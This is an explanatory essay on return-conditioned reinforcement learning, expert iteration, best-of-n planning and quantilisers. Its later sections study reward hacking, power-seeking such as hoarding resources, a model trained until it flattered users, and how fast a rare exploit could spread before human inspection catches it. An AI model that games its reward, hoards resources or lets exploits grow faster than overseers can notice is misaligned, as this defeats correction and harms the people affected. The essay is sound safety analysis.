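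Removing the value function doesn't necessarily make an agent worse at getting return. Chen and colleagues trained several methods on 10,000 episodes of random actions in the key task, where the reward arrives long after the agent picks up the key. Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method, and 1.6% for plain imitation. CQL has to pass value estimates back through every step between the key and the reward, while Decision Transformer receives the final return as an input at the first step.

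### When luck gets the credit

Paster and colleagues give a gambling example in which the prompt leads to a bad choice however much data the model has. The data-collecting policy takes each of three actions a third of the time. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of them pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, so it must average −6 the other half of the time.

If the model is prompted for a return of 1, it takes the certain action with probability 2/3 and the gamble with probability 1/3, because the certain action produced that return every time and the gamble produced it half the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although always taking the certain action would have returned 1. When Paster and colleagues trained a real Decision Transformer on this problem, its best average over the prompts they tried was −0.02, while CQL scored 1.

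The mistake comes from treating a win as evidence that the action was good. Conditioning on a return of 1 discards the episodes in which the gamble lost, so it always paid off in the episodes that remain. When the agent gambles at run time, it can still lose. The model correctly infers which actions tend to have preceded a return of 1, but the agent can't choose its luck, so those actions may not have the highest expected return.

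Prompting for a lower return can produce a higher average return, as the delivery robot shows. The lowest return in the records is 4, which occurs only on the canal path, on days when the lift bridge is up. A robot prompted for 4 will therefore take the canal path every time and average 10, while one prompted for 9 will take the high street and get 9.

How often an action appears in the data matters, as well as how lucky its outcomes were. In one version of an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, success gives a return of 1 and failure gives 0. The good action succeeds 99% of the time but appears in only 1% of the data, while the bad action succeeds 1% of the time and appears in 99%. Successful episodes therefore contain equal numbers of each, so a model prompted for success picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always picking the good action would average 0.99.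 The only other prompt in the data is for failure, which almost always leads to the bad action. No prompt raises the average above 0.5 unless someone retrains the model on its own successful episodes.

### How ESPER removes the luck

ESPER, the repair that Paster and colleagues propose, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. It has three steps.

First, a network is trained to sort the episodes into clusters so that the cluster label helps predict the agent's actions but not how the environment responded. A second network is trained to predict the next state using the label, and the clustering network is trained to make those predictions less accurate. In the gambling example, this should group the episodes by action, with the wins and losses of each gamble in the same cluster.

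Next, ESPER estimates the average return of each cluster. The gamble that sometimes returns 1 is now labelled −2.5, and the certain action is labelled 1. Finally, ESPER trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on these labels, so a prompt for 1 leads only to the certain action.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model with access to the whole history can reliably reach a target if and only if the target carries no extra information about the environment's random responses. An ordinary return fails this condition whenever luck affects it. In their gambling test, their method, ESPER, scored 1, matching CQL. On a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, ESPER scored 0.81, against 0.70 for CQL and 0.57 for Decision Transformer. Decision Transformer did no better with all of the 2048 episodes than with 5% of them. On Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes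 fails to block, ESPER scored 0.99, but the comparison is less clear because the paper gives Decision Transformer's best score as 0.8 in a table and 0.2 in the text.

ESPER's second step trains a network to estimate the expected return of a kind of behaviour. In practice, the network also takes the first state and action as input, so it is effectively a critic. Without it, prompting for a high return can't separate good actions from lucky ones.

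### How far short of the prompt the agent can fall

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the return a user asks for and the average return the agent achieves. For an episode of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and with unlimited training data,

requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The theorem has three assumptions. First, from every starting state, the data-collecting policy reaches exactly the requested return with probability at least α. Second, the environment is nearly deterministic: after any state and action, the reward or next state departs from a fixed rule with probability at most ε, although the starting state can be random. Third, the target falls by each reward received, which Decision Transformer ensures by subtracting each reward from the target.

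If ε is 0 and the user asks for the best achievable return, the agent is optimal, however small α is. Otherwise, the limit on its shortfall grows quickly. Take an episode of 10 steps with a maximum return of 10, and a target return that 1% of episodes reach. If one step in 10,000 departs from the rule, the agent may fall short by up to 0.0001 × 102 × 100 = 1.02. At one step in 1,000, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return.

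The term 1/α appears because a rare return may be due more to luck. Suppose the only available action gives a return of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, and the user asks for 1. Every episode that reached the target did so by luck, and the agent averages ε. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this case to show that the limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

### Learning from whole episodes

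With limited data, return-conditioning can perform very badly even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one with a good path that gives a reward of 1 for each correct action and a worse path that gives 0.5. The data-collecting policy chooses the correct action one time in ten on the good path and half the time on the worse one. A return of 3 takes three correct actions on the good path, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or six on the worse path, with probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, so that return is evidence that the policy took the worse path.

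Prompting for a return favours the good path only if that return is above H/2, which the worse path can't reach. Collecting one episode with such a return takes on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts, or ten billion for a 20-step episode (H = 20). A value-based method needs only data on each move, because it can calculate the total return from those.

The same weakness prevents a return-conditioned model from combining parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Suppose some couriers ride from the depot to the bridge and then always take a wrong turn, while others start at the market, reach the same bridge and deliver quickly. A value-based method learns from the market couriers that the bridge is a good place to be, and then that couriers from the depot should go there. A model conditioned on whole-trip returns has no recorded high-return trip from the depot to copy.

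Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two simulated tasks of this kind. In the easier one, a model could reach the useful junction by following the most common behaviour. A return-conditioned model that saw only the current state did almost as well as the value-based methods, but Decision Transformer failed completely because its input included the history, and no recorded episode with that history had reached the goal. When they added distracting episodes that left the starting area in another direction, both return-conditioned models failed. Results on larger benchmarks are similar. On a maze task that requires joining recorded paths, *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) lists scores of 4.3 for Decision Transformer and 71.2 for IQL, a value-based method.

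### How closely trained models follow the prompt

Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tried and matched almost perfectly on some, including the simulated runner HalfCheetah, but later work is less encouraging.

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained Decision Transformer to control a simulated four-legged robot. It collected far more return than requested at every target they tried. The network's first attention layer, which determines how much each input influences the others, gave most of its weight to states and very little to returns. Their alternative, RADT, processes the returns separately so that they always influence later layers. It reduced the average gap between requested and achieved return by 54.9% on robot-control tasks and 34.4% on Atari games.

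Tanaka and colleagues want this control so that, for example, a game designer can set an opponent's skill to suit the player. The overshooting also matters for safety, because asking an agent for a modest return won't restrain it if the network barely uses the request.

Yang and Zhang tested several models on nine robot-control datasets. They asked for returns across the benchmark's whole range and calculated the root-mean-square gap between the requested and achieved scores.

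| Model | What the critic does | Mean gap from the prompt | Mean task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | No critic | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| RADT | No critic | 18.6 | Not given for every dataset |
| QT | Pushes actions towards higher estimated value | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Penalises a higher prompt that leads to a lower-valued action | 9.0 | 95.2 |

RADT's advantage over Decision Transformer is about 13% here, well below the 54.9% that Tanaka and colleagues report. The two papers use different measures and datasets, and the model can't reach many of the returns requested in the newer test.

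That last point affects how much of the gap comes from the model ignoring the prompt. On one HalfCheetah dataset, collected by a single mediocre policy, Decision Transformer's task score was 42.6 and its gap was 29.2. If the requests run evenly from 0 to 100, a model that scored 42.6 whatever the prompt would have a gap of about 30. A model that matched every request up to 42.6 and scored 42.6 on higher ones would still have a gap of about 25. The measured gap is closer to that of the model that ignores the prompt, and Yang and Zhang report that Decision Transformer barely reacts to the prompt on this task. But a large part of the gap would remain even if the model matched every request within its range. Chen and colleagues tested HalfCheetah only up to a score of about 50 and used more varied data, which may be why they saw such close agreement.

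### Putting the critic back

QT, the Q-value regularised transformer, combines the usual imitation loss with a term that rewards actions the critic values highly. This raises its scores but makes it worse than a model without a critic at matching the return requested in the prompt. Yang and Zhang explain that such methods favour the highest-valued actions whatever return the user requests, so a user who asks QT for a low return may still get an agent that pursues a high one.

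Q-ALIGN DT, Yang and Zhang's own method, uses the critic only to check how actions rank. During training, it raises or lowers the requested return by a random amount and compares the model's new action with its old one. The model is penalised if the critic gives the new action a lower value after the request is raised, or a higher value after it is lowered. In tests on HalfCheetah, the trained model ran faster when a higher return was requested.

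An agent that follows modest return requests can still maximise when the requested return is extremely high. Yang and Zhang prove that, for a fixed critic and data that cover every action, the model's choice approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. They also train the critic on the actions the model would take if asked for a higher return. If the increase is large enough, this training approximates Q-learning within the range of the data.

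Chen and colleagues suggested that Decision Transformer avoids a common failure of value-based methods, exploiting errors in a learned value function, because it never optimises one. Q-ALIGN DT is less protected from this failure when prompted for high returns, although its imitation loss still pulls it towards the recorded actions.

Recent work on safety constraints has also moved back towards explicit optimisation. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers agents prompted with both a return and a cost, where cost might count collisions. The user wants the cost to stay below a limit, but training teaches the model to match the number it receives. Bai and colleagues extend the limit on the shortfall to this case and find that α must be the probability of getting the requested return and cost together. If 10% of episodes have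 a high return and 10% have a low cost, but only one in 1,000 has both, then α is 0.001. They report that only adding a cost prompt can lead to constraint violations, especially when the data contain few low-cost episodes. Their method, RCDT, adds an explicit cost penalty, gives more weight to episodes with a good balance of return and cost, and uses a critic to steer the model towards high return.

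### Asking for more than the data contain

If no recorded episode reached the requested return, both P(g|s,a) and P(g|s) are zero and the formula gives 0/0. The agent's behaviour then depends on how the network generalises from lower returns.

Chen and colleagues prompted Decision Transformer for more than the best recorded score on the Atari game Seaquest and concluded that it can sometimes extrapolate. The model started from a low level, scoring 2.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' controlled tests, prompting for an unseen return didn't enable the models to combine parts of different episodes. The model succeeded on the easier of the two tasks because it defaulted to the most common behaviour in the data. Prompting for an enormous return therefore doesn't reliably make an ordinary return-conditioned model maximise return, although Q-ALIGN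 DT's training is designed to have roughly that effect.

### Reward hacking and power-seeking

A high prompt can also select very strongly for mistakes in the reward, but only those exploited in the data. Suppose one trip in 1,000 in the couriers' records has a return of 19, because the courier triggered the depot's delivery scanner after a minute and went home. A robot prompted for 19, the highest return on record, would copy this trip every time, at a divergence of 6.9 nats from the couriers' habits. If no courier had done this, β would be zero for that behaviour and the formula would give it zero probability at any prompt.

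The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources. If couriers who hoarded spare batteries tended to have higher returns, prompting for a high return would make hoarding more likely, even with no critic and no step that maximises return. The experiments in these papers measure returns, costs and how closely agents follow the prompt. None of the papers sets out to test return-conditioned agents for power-seeking.

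The nearest result comes from the key task, where the agent picks up a key for no immediate reward because every episode with a return of 1 included that step. This looks like instrumental behaviour, but Chen and colleagues don't report what happens when the door no longer needs a key. The formula suggests that the model would still pick up the key unless its data also included doors that visibly need no key. To test for hoarding, an experimenter could raise the requested return and see whether the robot collects more spare batteries.

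## What happens when a model is retrained on its own high-return behaviour?

Repeatedly retraining a model on its own highest-return episodes turns imitation into a way of maximising return. Each update is still ordinary prediction, and no network estimates value. But the reward determines which episodes the model learns from, and the effect of this selection accumulates with each round.

In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example of a rare good action, a model prompted for success picks the good and bad actions equally often, so it succeeds only 50% of the time. Suppose the next model is trained only on that model's successes. The bad action almost always fails, so nearly all the successes come from the good one, and the next model picks it 99% of the time. This raises the success rate to 98%, and a second round of retraining raises it to 99%, the best possible.

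### The loop

The model acts, a scorer rates each episode, and engineers either keep only the best episodes or label every episode with its return. They then train the model to predict the actions in those episodes, and the retrained model acts in the next round. Training on only the best episodes is called filtered imitation, and repeating the cycle is called expert iteration.

*Aviary* (2024) used expert iteration to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scientific tasks such as molecular cloning. At first the model failed so often that the filter rejected most of its episodes, and learning was very slow. The researchers therefore began by training it to copy 2,841 valid episodes, then ran eight more epochs on episodes it produced as it improved.

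*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) labels episodes instead of discarding them. It starts with a store of the highest-return recordings and a return-conditioned model trained on recorded data. In each round, the model receives a high target return and plays one episode, which replaces the oldest in the store. The program labels the new episode with the return it achieved, and the model trains on the store by predicting actions. Training also keeps the randomness of the model's actions from falling too low, so it keeps trying new ones.

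### Why filtering follows the policy gradient

Suppose a model π_old produces answers and a checker gives each a reward R(y) of 0 or 1. Filtered imitation adjusts a new model π_θ to raise

L(θ) = E[R(y) ln π_θ(y)], with y drawn from π_old.

Multiplying by R(y) removes the failures, so the training is ordinary prediction on the successes. The gradient is E[R(y) ∇ ln π_θ(y)]. At the start of the round, π_θ equals π_old, so this is the REINFORCE gradient of expected return.

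*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradients for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning gradient averages over an expert's answers rather than the model's own, and it has no reward term. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers, filtered by a 0/1 reward, removes both differences.

The match is exact only for the first step, because later steps reuse answers from π_old. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain what happens over the rest of the round: when rewards are sparse, fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on expected return. One way to derive such a bound is to use the fact that x is always at least 1 + ln x. Setting x to π_θ(y)/π_old(y) gives

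J(θ) ≥ p + E[R(y) ln (π_θ(y)/π_old(y))],

where p is the old model's success rate. The two sides are equal at the start of the round and then separate. If the old model succeeded 25% of the time and the new one reproduces its successes perfectly, the true success rate is 100%, but the bound guarantees only 60%. Qin and Springenberg reweight the data to tighten the bound, and report that this behaves more like reinforcement learning and can perform better.

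Discarding failures also limits how much a model can improve in one round of retraining. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that a model trained without negative examples stays closer to the model that produced the data, so progress stalls until engineers draw new samples.

### How the pressure compounds

Suppose engineers keep the top 10% of episodes in each round and the model learns to reproduce them exactly. If return depends only on what the agent does, each round adds −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats, of KL divergence from the original behaviour. After three rounds, the total is 6.9 nats and the model produces only what was originally the top 0.1% of its behaviour. If luck also affects return, some of the kept episodes were just lucky, so behaviour shifts by less. Either way, no behaviour can become more than ten times as common in one round.

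The loop also makes strong selection possible with far fewer episodes. To collect 100 episodes from the top 0.1% directly, engineers would need to sample about 100,000 from the base model. Keeping the best 100 of 1,000 episodes in each of three rounds takes 3,000.

Real networks sometimes produce behaviour that was in none of their training episodes, and the next round of retraining reinforces it if it scores well. Prompting alone can only select behaviour that the data collectors showed or that the network extrapolates, but repeated retraining can find new behaviour and then make it common.

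This discovery needs outside information. In a 2022 exchange about the online decision transformer, Tomek Korbak pointed out that improvement comes from access to the environment and its reward. If a model imagined whole episodes, including the rewards, and trained on all of them, the average update would be zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the policy gradient. The model needs the environment to find out what an action leads to, and the reward to select which results to repeat. If the reward has a loophole, the model will learn to exploit it in the same way.

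### When relabelling goes wrong

Labelling failed attempts with the outcomes they achieved uses more of the data, but it can make a good agent worse when outcomes are partly random. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio et al., 2022) proves this with an example that works like two buttons and two lamps. Each button lights its own lamp 60% of the time and the other lamp 40% of the time. The user asks for each lamp equally often.

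Suppose the agent starts with the best policy, pressing the button that matches the request, which succeeds 60% of the time. Of the episodes that end with the left lamp lit, 60% began with the left button and 40% with the right. Relabelling treats all of them as examples of how to light the left lamp, so the retrained agent presses the wrong button 40% of the time. Its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% and stays there, even with more samples or more rounds of retraining.

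Keeping only the episodes that lit the requested lamp avoids this. An agent that already presses the right button keeps pressing it, and one that starts at random presses it 98% of the time after ten rounds. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that this version is the same as reward-weighted regression, an older method. Earlier work proved that reward-weighted regression converges to an optimal policy, given unlimited samples and a model that can represent any policy.

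The 2025 paper also proves that relabelling reaches an optimal policy when the environment has no randomness. After any finite number of rounds, its performance is close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. The paper proves this for unlimited rounds only in two special cases, or when each update mixes in some random action, as the online decision transformer roughly does. In some environments with more randomness, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can change performance a lot. All these results assume a finite environment and unlimited data, so they describe what the loop would do with a perfect learner.

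### What the online decision transformer gained

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, with 200,000 steps of practice after the initial training. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, its score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. Across eight locomotion datasets, its scores rose by 49.7 points in total. Scores for IQL, the value-based method, rose by only 5.6 points, but IQL started higher and the final totals were similar.

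More than 60% of that gain came from the one Hopper dataset. On HalfCheetah the loop gained almost nothing, finishing at 42.2 and 40.4 on the two datasets. Soft actor-critic, which learns a value function and started without recorded data, reached 55.7 in the same number of steps. The loop can therefore progress slowly even though, in theory, it tends towards high return.

*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) replaces the prediction updates with reinforcement-learning gradients, so some current work on these models again optimises return explicitly.

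### The case for retraining as a safer method

Sam Marks argued in 2022 that this loop might keep some of the safety of imitation while producing more capable agents. A model that imitates people picks up habits that the reward leaves out. If nobody in the records knocks over vases, the model probably won't either, even if doing so would raise its score. But such a model can't do much better than the people it copies. Training it on its own episodes raises that limit, and Marks expected it to do so gradually. At first the model would rarely produce a deceptive strategy, even one that scored well, and the strategy might take many rounds to become common, giving people time to notice and penalise it.

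How strongly the loop optimises for return depends on the return that the agent is asked for. Marks compared a fixed target to a satisficer, which settles for a good enough result. He preferred a moving target, such as the 95th percentile of past returns. This resembles a quantiliser, which samples at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. He was more nervous about weighting episodes by the exponential of their return, because the agent would then be likely to choose an action with a very high return even if that action was rare in the training data. That seemed to him much closer to optimising. He noted separately that this weighting gives the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

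Zheng and colleagues' results weaken the comparison with a satisficer. They set the fixed target at twice the expert's return, which the agent would be very unlikely to reach, so it had no point where it would settle. They also tried setting the target at percentiles of the stored returns. The fixed target performed better than the percentiles, and higher percentiles performed better than lower ones, so an engineer who wants performance would have a reason to avoid the version Marks preferred.

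Retraining also made the prompt less useful for limiting the model's return. Before retraining, the Hopper model's return rose with the requested return up to about 0.85 on the paper's scale. Afterwards, it stopped rising once the request reached about 0.1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy. A user who asked the retrained model for a modest return would get nearly its best performance.

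The comparison with a quantiliser has a different problem, because retraining changes the base distribution. If an agent aims for the top 5% of its current behaviour in each round, and each round achieves this exactly, then after three rounds it produces the top 0.0125% of its original behaviour. A quantiliser's safety guarantee depends on staying close to a trusted base distribution, and only the original human data was trusted.

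### Would bad behaviour appear slowly?

We can check Marks's claim about speed with the compounding calculation. Suppose one episode in a million contains an exploit that always scores in the top 10%, and engineers retrain the model on the top 10% of episodes each round. The exploit then becomes ten times as common each round until every episode contains it. For the last column, we assume that people inspect 100 episodes after each round.

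| Rounds completed | Share of episodes with the exploit | Chance that the inspection finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | All | 100% |

The exploit is almost invisible for three rounds and universal three rounds later. People would probably notice it before it took over, but they might have only one or two rounds to act. Keeping the top half instead would double the exploit's share each round, so it would take about seven rounds, rather than two, to rise from 1% to 100%. This supports Marks's suggestion that engineers could tune the rate of change, though the model would also improve more slowly.

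These figures assume enough episodes for the exploit to appear in the first round. With 1,000 episodes a round, that would happen in only about one run in 1,000. In the other runs, the exploit might appear later by chance, and more suddenly.

Marks also suggested drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human records. Under plain imitation, this would limit the exploit to about half of all episodes. It would help less with a return-conditioned model, because a prompt for high return would select the exploit from the mixed data.

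He raised several objections to his own case. If the agent practises for long enough, it could come to treat reward hacking and deception as normal and high-scoring. Bad behaviour might differ only slightly from good behaviour, so it could appear suddenly. The model might also represent human behaviour in an unexpected way, for example as planning three moves ahead, so that a small change to four moves produces strange behaviour. And prediction training doesn't rule out the model learning a hidden goal of its own.

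### Tests of reward hacking

Marks proposed testing the loop in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, an agent meant to water tomatoes can put a bucket on its head so that every tomato looks watered. The agent would first learn from humans who do the job properly, then practise on its own while researchers recorded how quickly its use of the bucket increased. He also suggested checking whether an agent would find a known bug in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. Nobody appears to have published either test with an online decision transformer.

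The nearest equivalent experiment used expert iteration on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the model on the best of several sampled answers to tasks that rewarded hacks such as flattering the user. Its rate of reward hacking on four sets of tasks it had not trained on rose by a factor of 2.6. The training also reinforced kinds of reasoning associated with reward hacking. Training the model to predict selected samples was therefore enough to spread hacking to new tasks, without a policy-gradient step. But the training tasks rewarded hacks from the beginning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long a rare exploit would take to emerge.

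Newer evidence comes mostly from ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives language-model agents tasks with tools and opportunities to cheat. It finds substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extensive reinforcement learning, than in its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks. The comparison is between more and less reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether expert iteration to the same score would have produced less hacking.

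*HexIt* (2026) compares the update rules on a harmless problem, dividing solid shapes into six-sided blocks. Expert iteration improved the policy, while every policy-gradient update made it worse. PPO and GRPO collapsed without a safeguard. With one, they stopped after 20 of 1,000 planned steps in each iteration and still lost between a third and more than half of their wins by the third iteration. The test was small, and the policy-gradient methods trained on a more detailed reward than the accept-or-reject signal used for expert iteration. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that expert iteration must be the gentler method. On a task with an exploitable checker, a method that improves the policy more reliably could also make it better at exploiting the checker.

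## Does choosing the best of several sampled plans bring optimisation back?

Choosing the best of several sampled plans does bring optimisation back, and how much depends on how many plans the agent samples. A scorer determines which plan the agent carries out, as a value function would have. This selection happens at run time, so unlike expert iteration it leaves the model unchanged. If the highest-scoring plans take far more resources than the task needs, sampling more plans makes the agent more likely to carry out one of them.

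### How much pressure selection adds

To calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n, replace each output's score with its percentile u, the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the log ratio of these densities:

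average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n−1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n−1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes over 60 times as much computation and roughly triples the pressure.

The derivation assumes that no output is sampled twice. When repeats are possible, the formula is only an upper bound, as in the coin example. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the true divergence is within 2n(n−1)δ of the formula. For page-long plans that each have a probability of at most one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

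An agent can also select at every step instead of once per plan. Choosing the best of four options at each of ten steps takes 40 draws, but the divergence can reach 6.4 nats, more than for best-of-1,000 on whole plans. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting block by block generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates per selection.

Selection can come very close to the result of reward training. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe a version of best-of-n in which n is 1 plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. Reward training with a KL penalty aims for the highest average score at a given divergence from the original model. When scores are uniformly distributed, the random version matches that optimal score with at most 0.007 nats of extra divergence,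 without updating the model's weights.

### Planners built this way

Several planners pair a model that predicts plausible behaviour with a separate estimate of return. The Trajectory Transformer, which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2021, learns to predict recorded states, actions and rewards. It plans by beam search, extending several partial plans one step at a time and keeping the best few. It ranks them by their predicted rewards so far plus a value estimate, which is an estimate of the reward still to come, whereas a language model normally uses beam search to find the most probable text.

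Janner and other colleagues followed it in 2022 with Diffuser, a planner that starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a whole plan remains. A second network predicts the plan's return, and its gradient shifts the plan towards a higher return at each stage. The optimisation pressure depends on how strongly the gradient is applied, so the ln n limit on choosing the best of n plans doesn't apply.

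Language-model agents can do the same with written plans. The model drafts several, then a reward model, or the same model with a different prompt, ranks them.

In all these designs, the whole system can be goal-directed even if the part that proposes plans is not. Suppose the delivery robot's proposer copies the couriers' habits, and its scorer has data on which roads are open. If the company closes the canal path, the proposer will still suggest it on one draw in five, but the scorer will rank it last. With four draws, the robot will almost always find an open route, so it passes the route-blocking test that its proposer would fail on its own.

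### When the best-scoring plans take too much

Suppose 0.1% of the plans a model proposes take far more resources than the task needs, for example by reserving every van in the city to deliver one parcel. These plans score highest because spare vans make delivery slightly more certain and the score doesn't count the harm to other people. Best-of-100 picks such a plan whenever at least one is among the 100 samples, which happens 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% of the time.

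Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 1% of plans. All the van-hoarding plans are in that group and make up a tenth of it, so the quantiliser picks a van-hoarding plan 10% of the time.

| n, or 1/q | Best-of-n picks a hoarding plan | Quantiliser picks one | Best-of-n divergence | Quantiliser divergence |
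|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 3.62 nats | 4.61 nats |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 5.91 nats | 6.91 nats |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 100% | 8.21 nats | 9.21 nats |

At matched settings, the quantiliser is no safer than best-of-n in this case. Best-of-n can only keep a plan it has drawn, and n draws produce a given kind of plan with at most n times its base probability. So best-of-100 and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 have the same upper limit, 100 times the base probability. The quantiliser's plans score slightly higher on average, at the 99.5th percentile instead of the 99.0th.

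Both methods use only the ranking, so the hoarding plans become no more likely if their scores rise further above the rest. In reward training with a KL penalty, the size of the gap also matters, because the optimum multiplies each plan's probability by e^(R/β). If the hoarding plans scored 10β more than all the others, their share would rise from 0.1% to 96%.

### Deriving the quantiliser's guarantee

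Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. A quantiliser keeps the highest-scoring actions up to a total base probability of q, counting only part of the probability of the action at the cut-off if necessary. It then divides the probabilities it kept by q so that they sum to 1. No action's probability can therefore exceed D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be some harm that the score ignores, and suppose it is never negative. Then

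average harm under the quantiliser = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the resulting limits on expected cost as 10 times that of the base distribution for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If the couriers' plans cause an average of £1 of unnoticed damage, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will cause at most £100 on average. A maximiser might always choose the one plan in a million that does £1 million of damage.

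Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilisation if all we know is the base distribution's average harm. A strategy that sometimes takes an action the demonstrators never took has no guarantee. Quantilisation's guarantee also fails if the score leaves out unlimited benefits as well as harms. The demonstrators might do well overall because of something valuable in their low-scoring actions, and a quantiliser would discard those actions.

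Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from the designer's aim. In Mountain Car, the aim was to reach the finish quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right, so a reinforcement-learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, the score rewarded leaning forward, and the agent fell over. In Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points endlessly. On all three tasks, the quantilisers achieved the designer's aim better than the reinforcement-learning agents did.

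Quantilisers compared less favourably with plain imitation. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation on Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied. Carey's quantilisers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring recordings, so they only approximated the ideal quantiliser. They also had little training data at low q, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

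### Bad bases and repeated choices

The guarantee helps little if the base distribution is bad. If a reward-trained model proposes the plans and 2% of them hoard vans, the upper bound on the probability of choosing a hoarding plan at q = 0.01 is 200%, which rules nothing out. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that quantilising a generative model loses the formal guarantee about how bad its actions can be relative to normal human ones. Quantilising such a model can also mean sampling from the actions of very capable agents, some of which may be misaligned or deceptive. Picking from the top 1% takes about 100 samples per action to get 4.6 nats of optimisation, and the post suggests that a larger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive.

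MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The limit on how much more likely a quantiliser can make an action applies to each choice separately, so it multiplies over several choices. Suppose hoarding takes six steps and couriers take each one 10% of the time, independently of the others, so they hoard on one trip in a million. If the hoarding step always has the highest score, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses one step at a time will take all six steps on every trip.

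An engineer could have the quantiliser choose a whole policy at once, which would limit hoarding to one trip in 100,000. But the agent would then have to decide before setting off how to respond to every surprise. Choosing the best of n at every step has the same problem.

### Reward hacking at inference time

Choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

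*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the effect in 2022 by treating one reward model's scores as the true scores and training other reward models on its preferences. Optimising too far against these imperfect models lowered the true score. Khalaf and colleagues used the same approach for best-of-n in 2025. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and they scored the answers with small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs a quarter of the comparisons were wrong. When reward hacking occurred, the true score peaked at some value of n and then fell. With the worst reward models, any selection made the answers worse than the base model's.

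The scorer's errors needn't be widespread to matter. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the scorer wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples, choosing among them at random, but favouring those with high scores, achieved a true score about 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring one.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers, rises and then falls as n grows. The paper's alternative applies the reinforcement-learning principle of being pessimistic about uncertain estimates, and it keeps improving with more samples. Sampling more therefore doesn't have to cause over-optimisation, but avoiding it requires a better way of scoring the samples.

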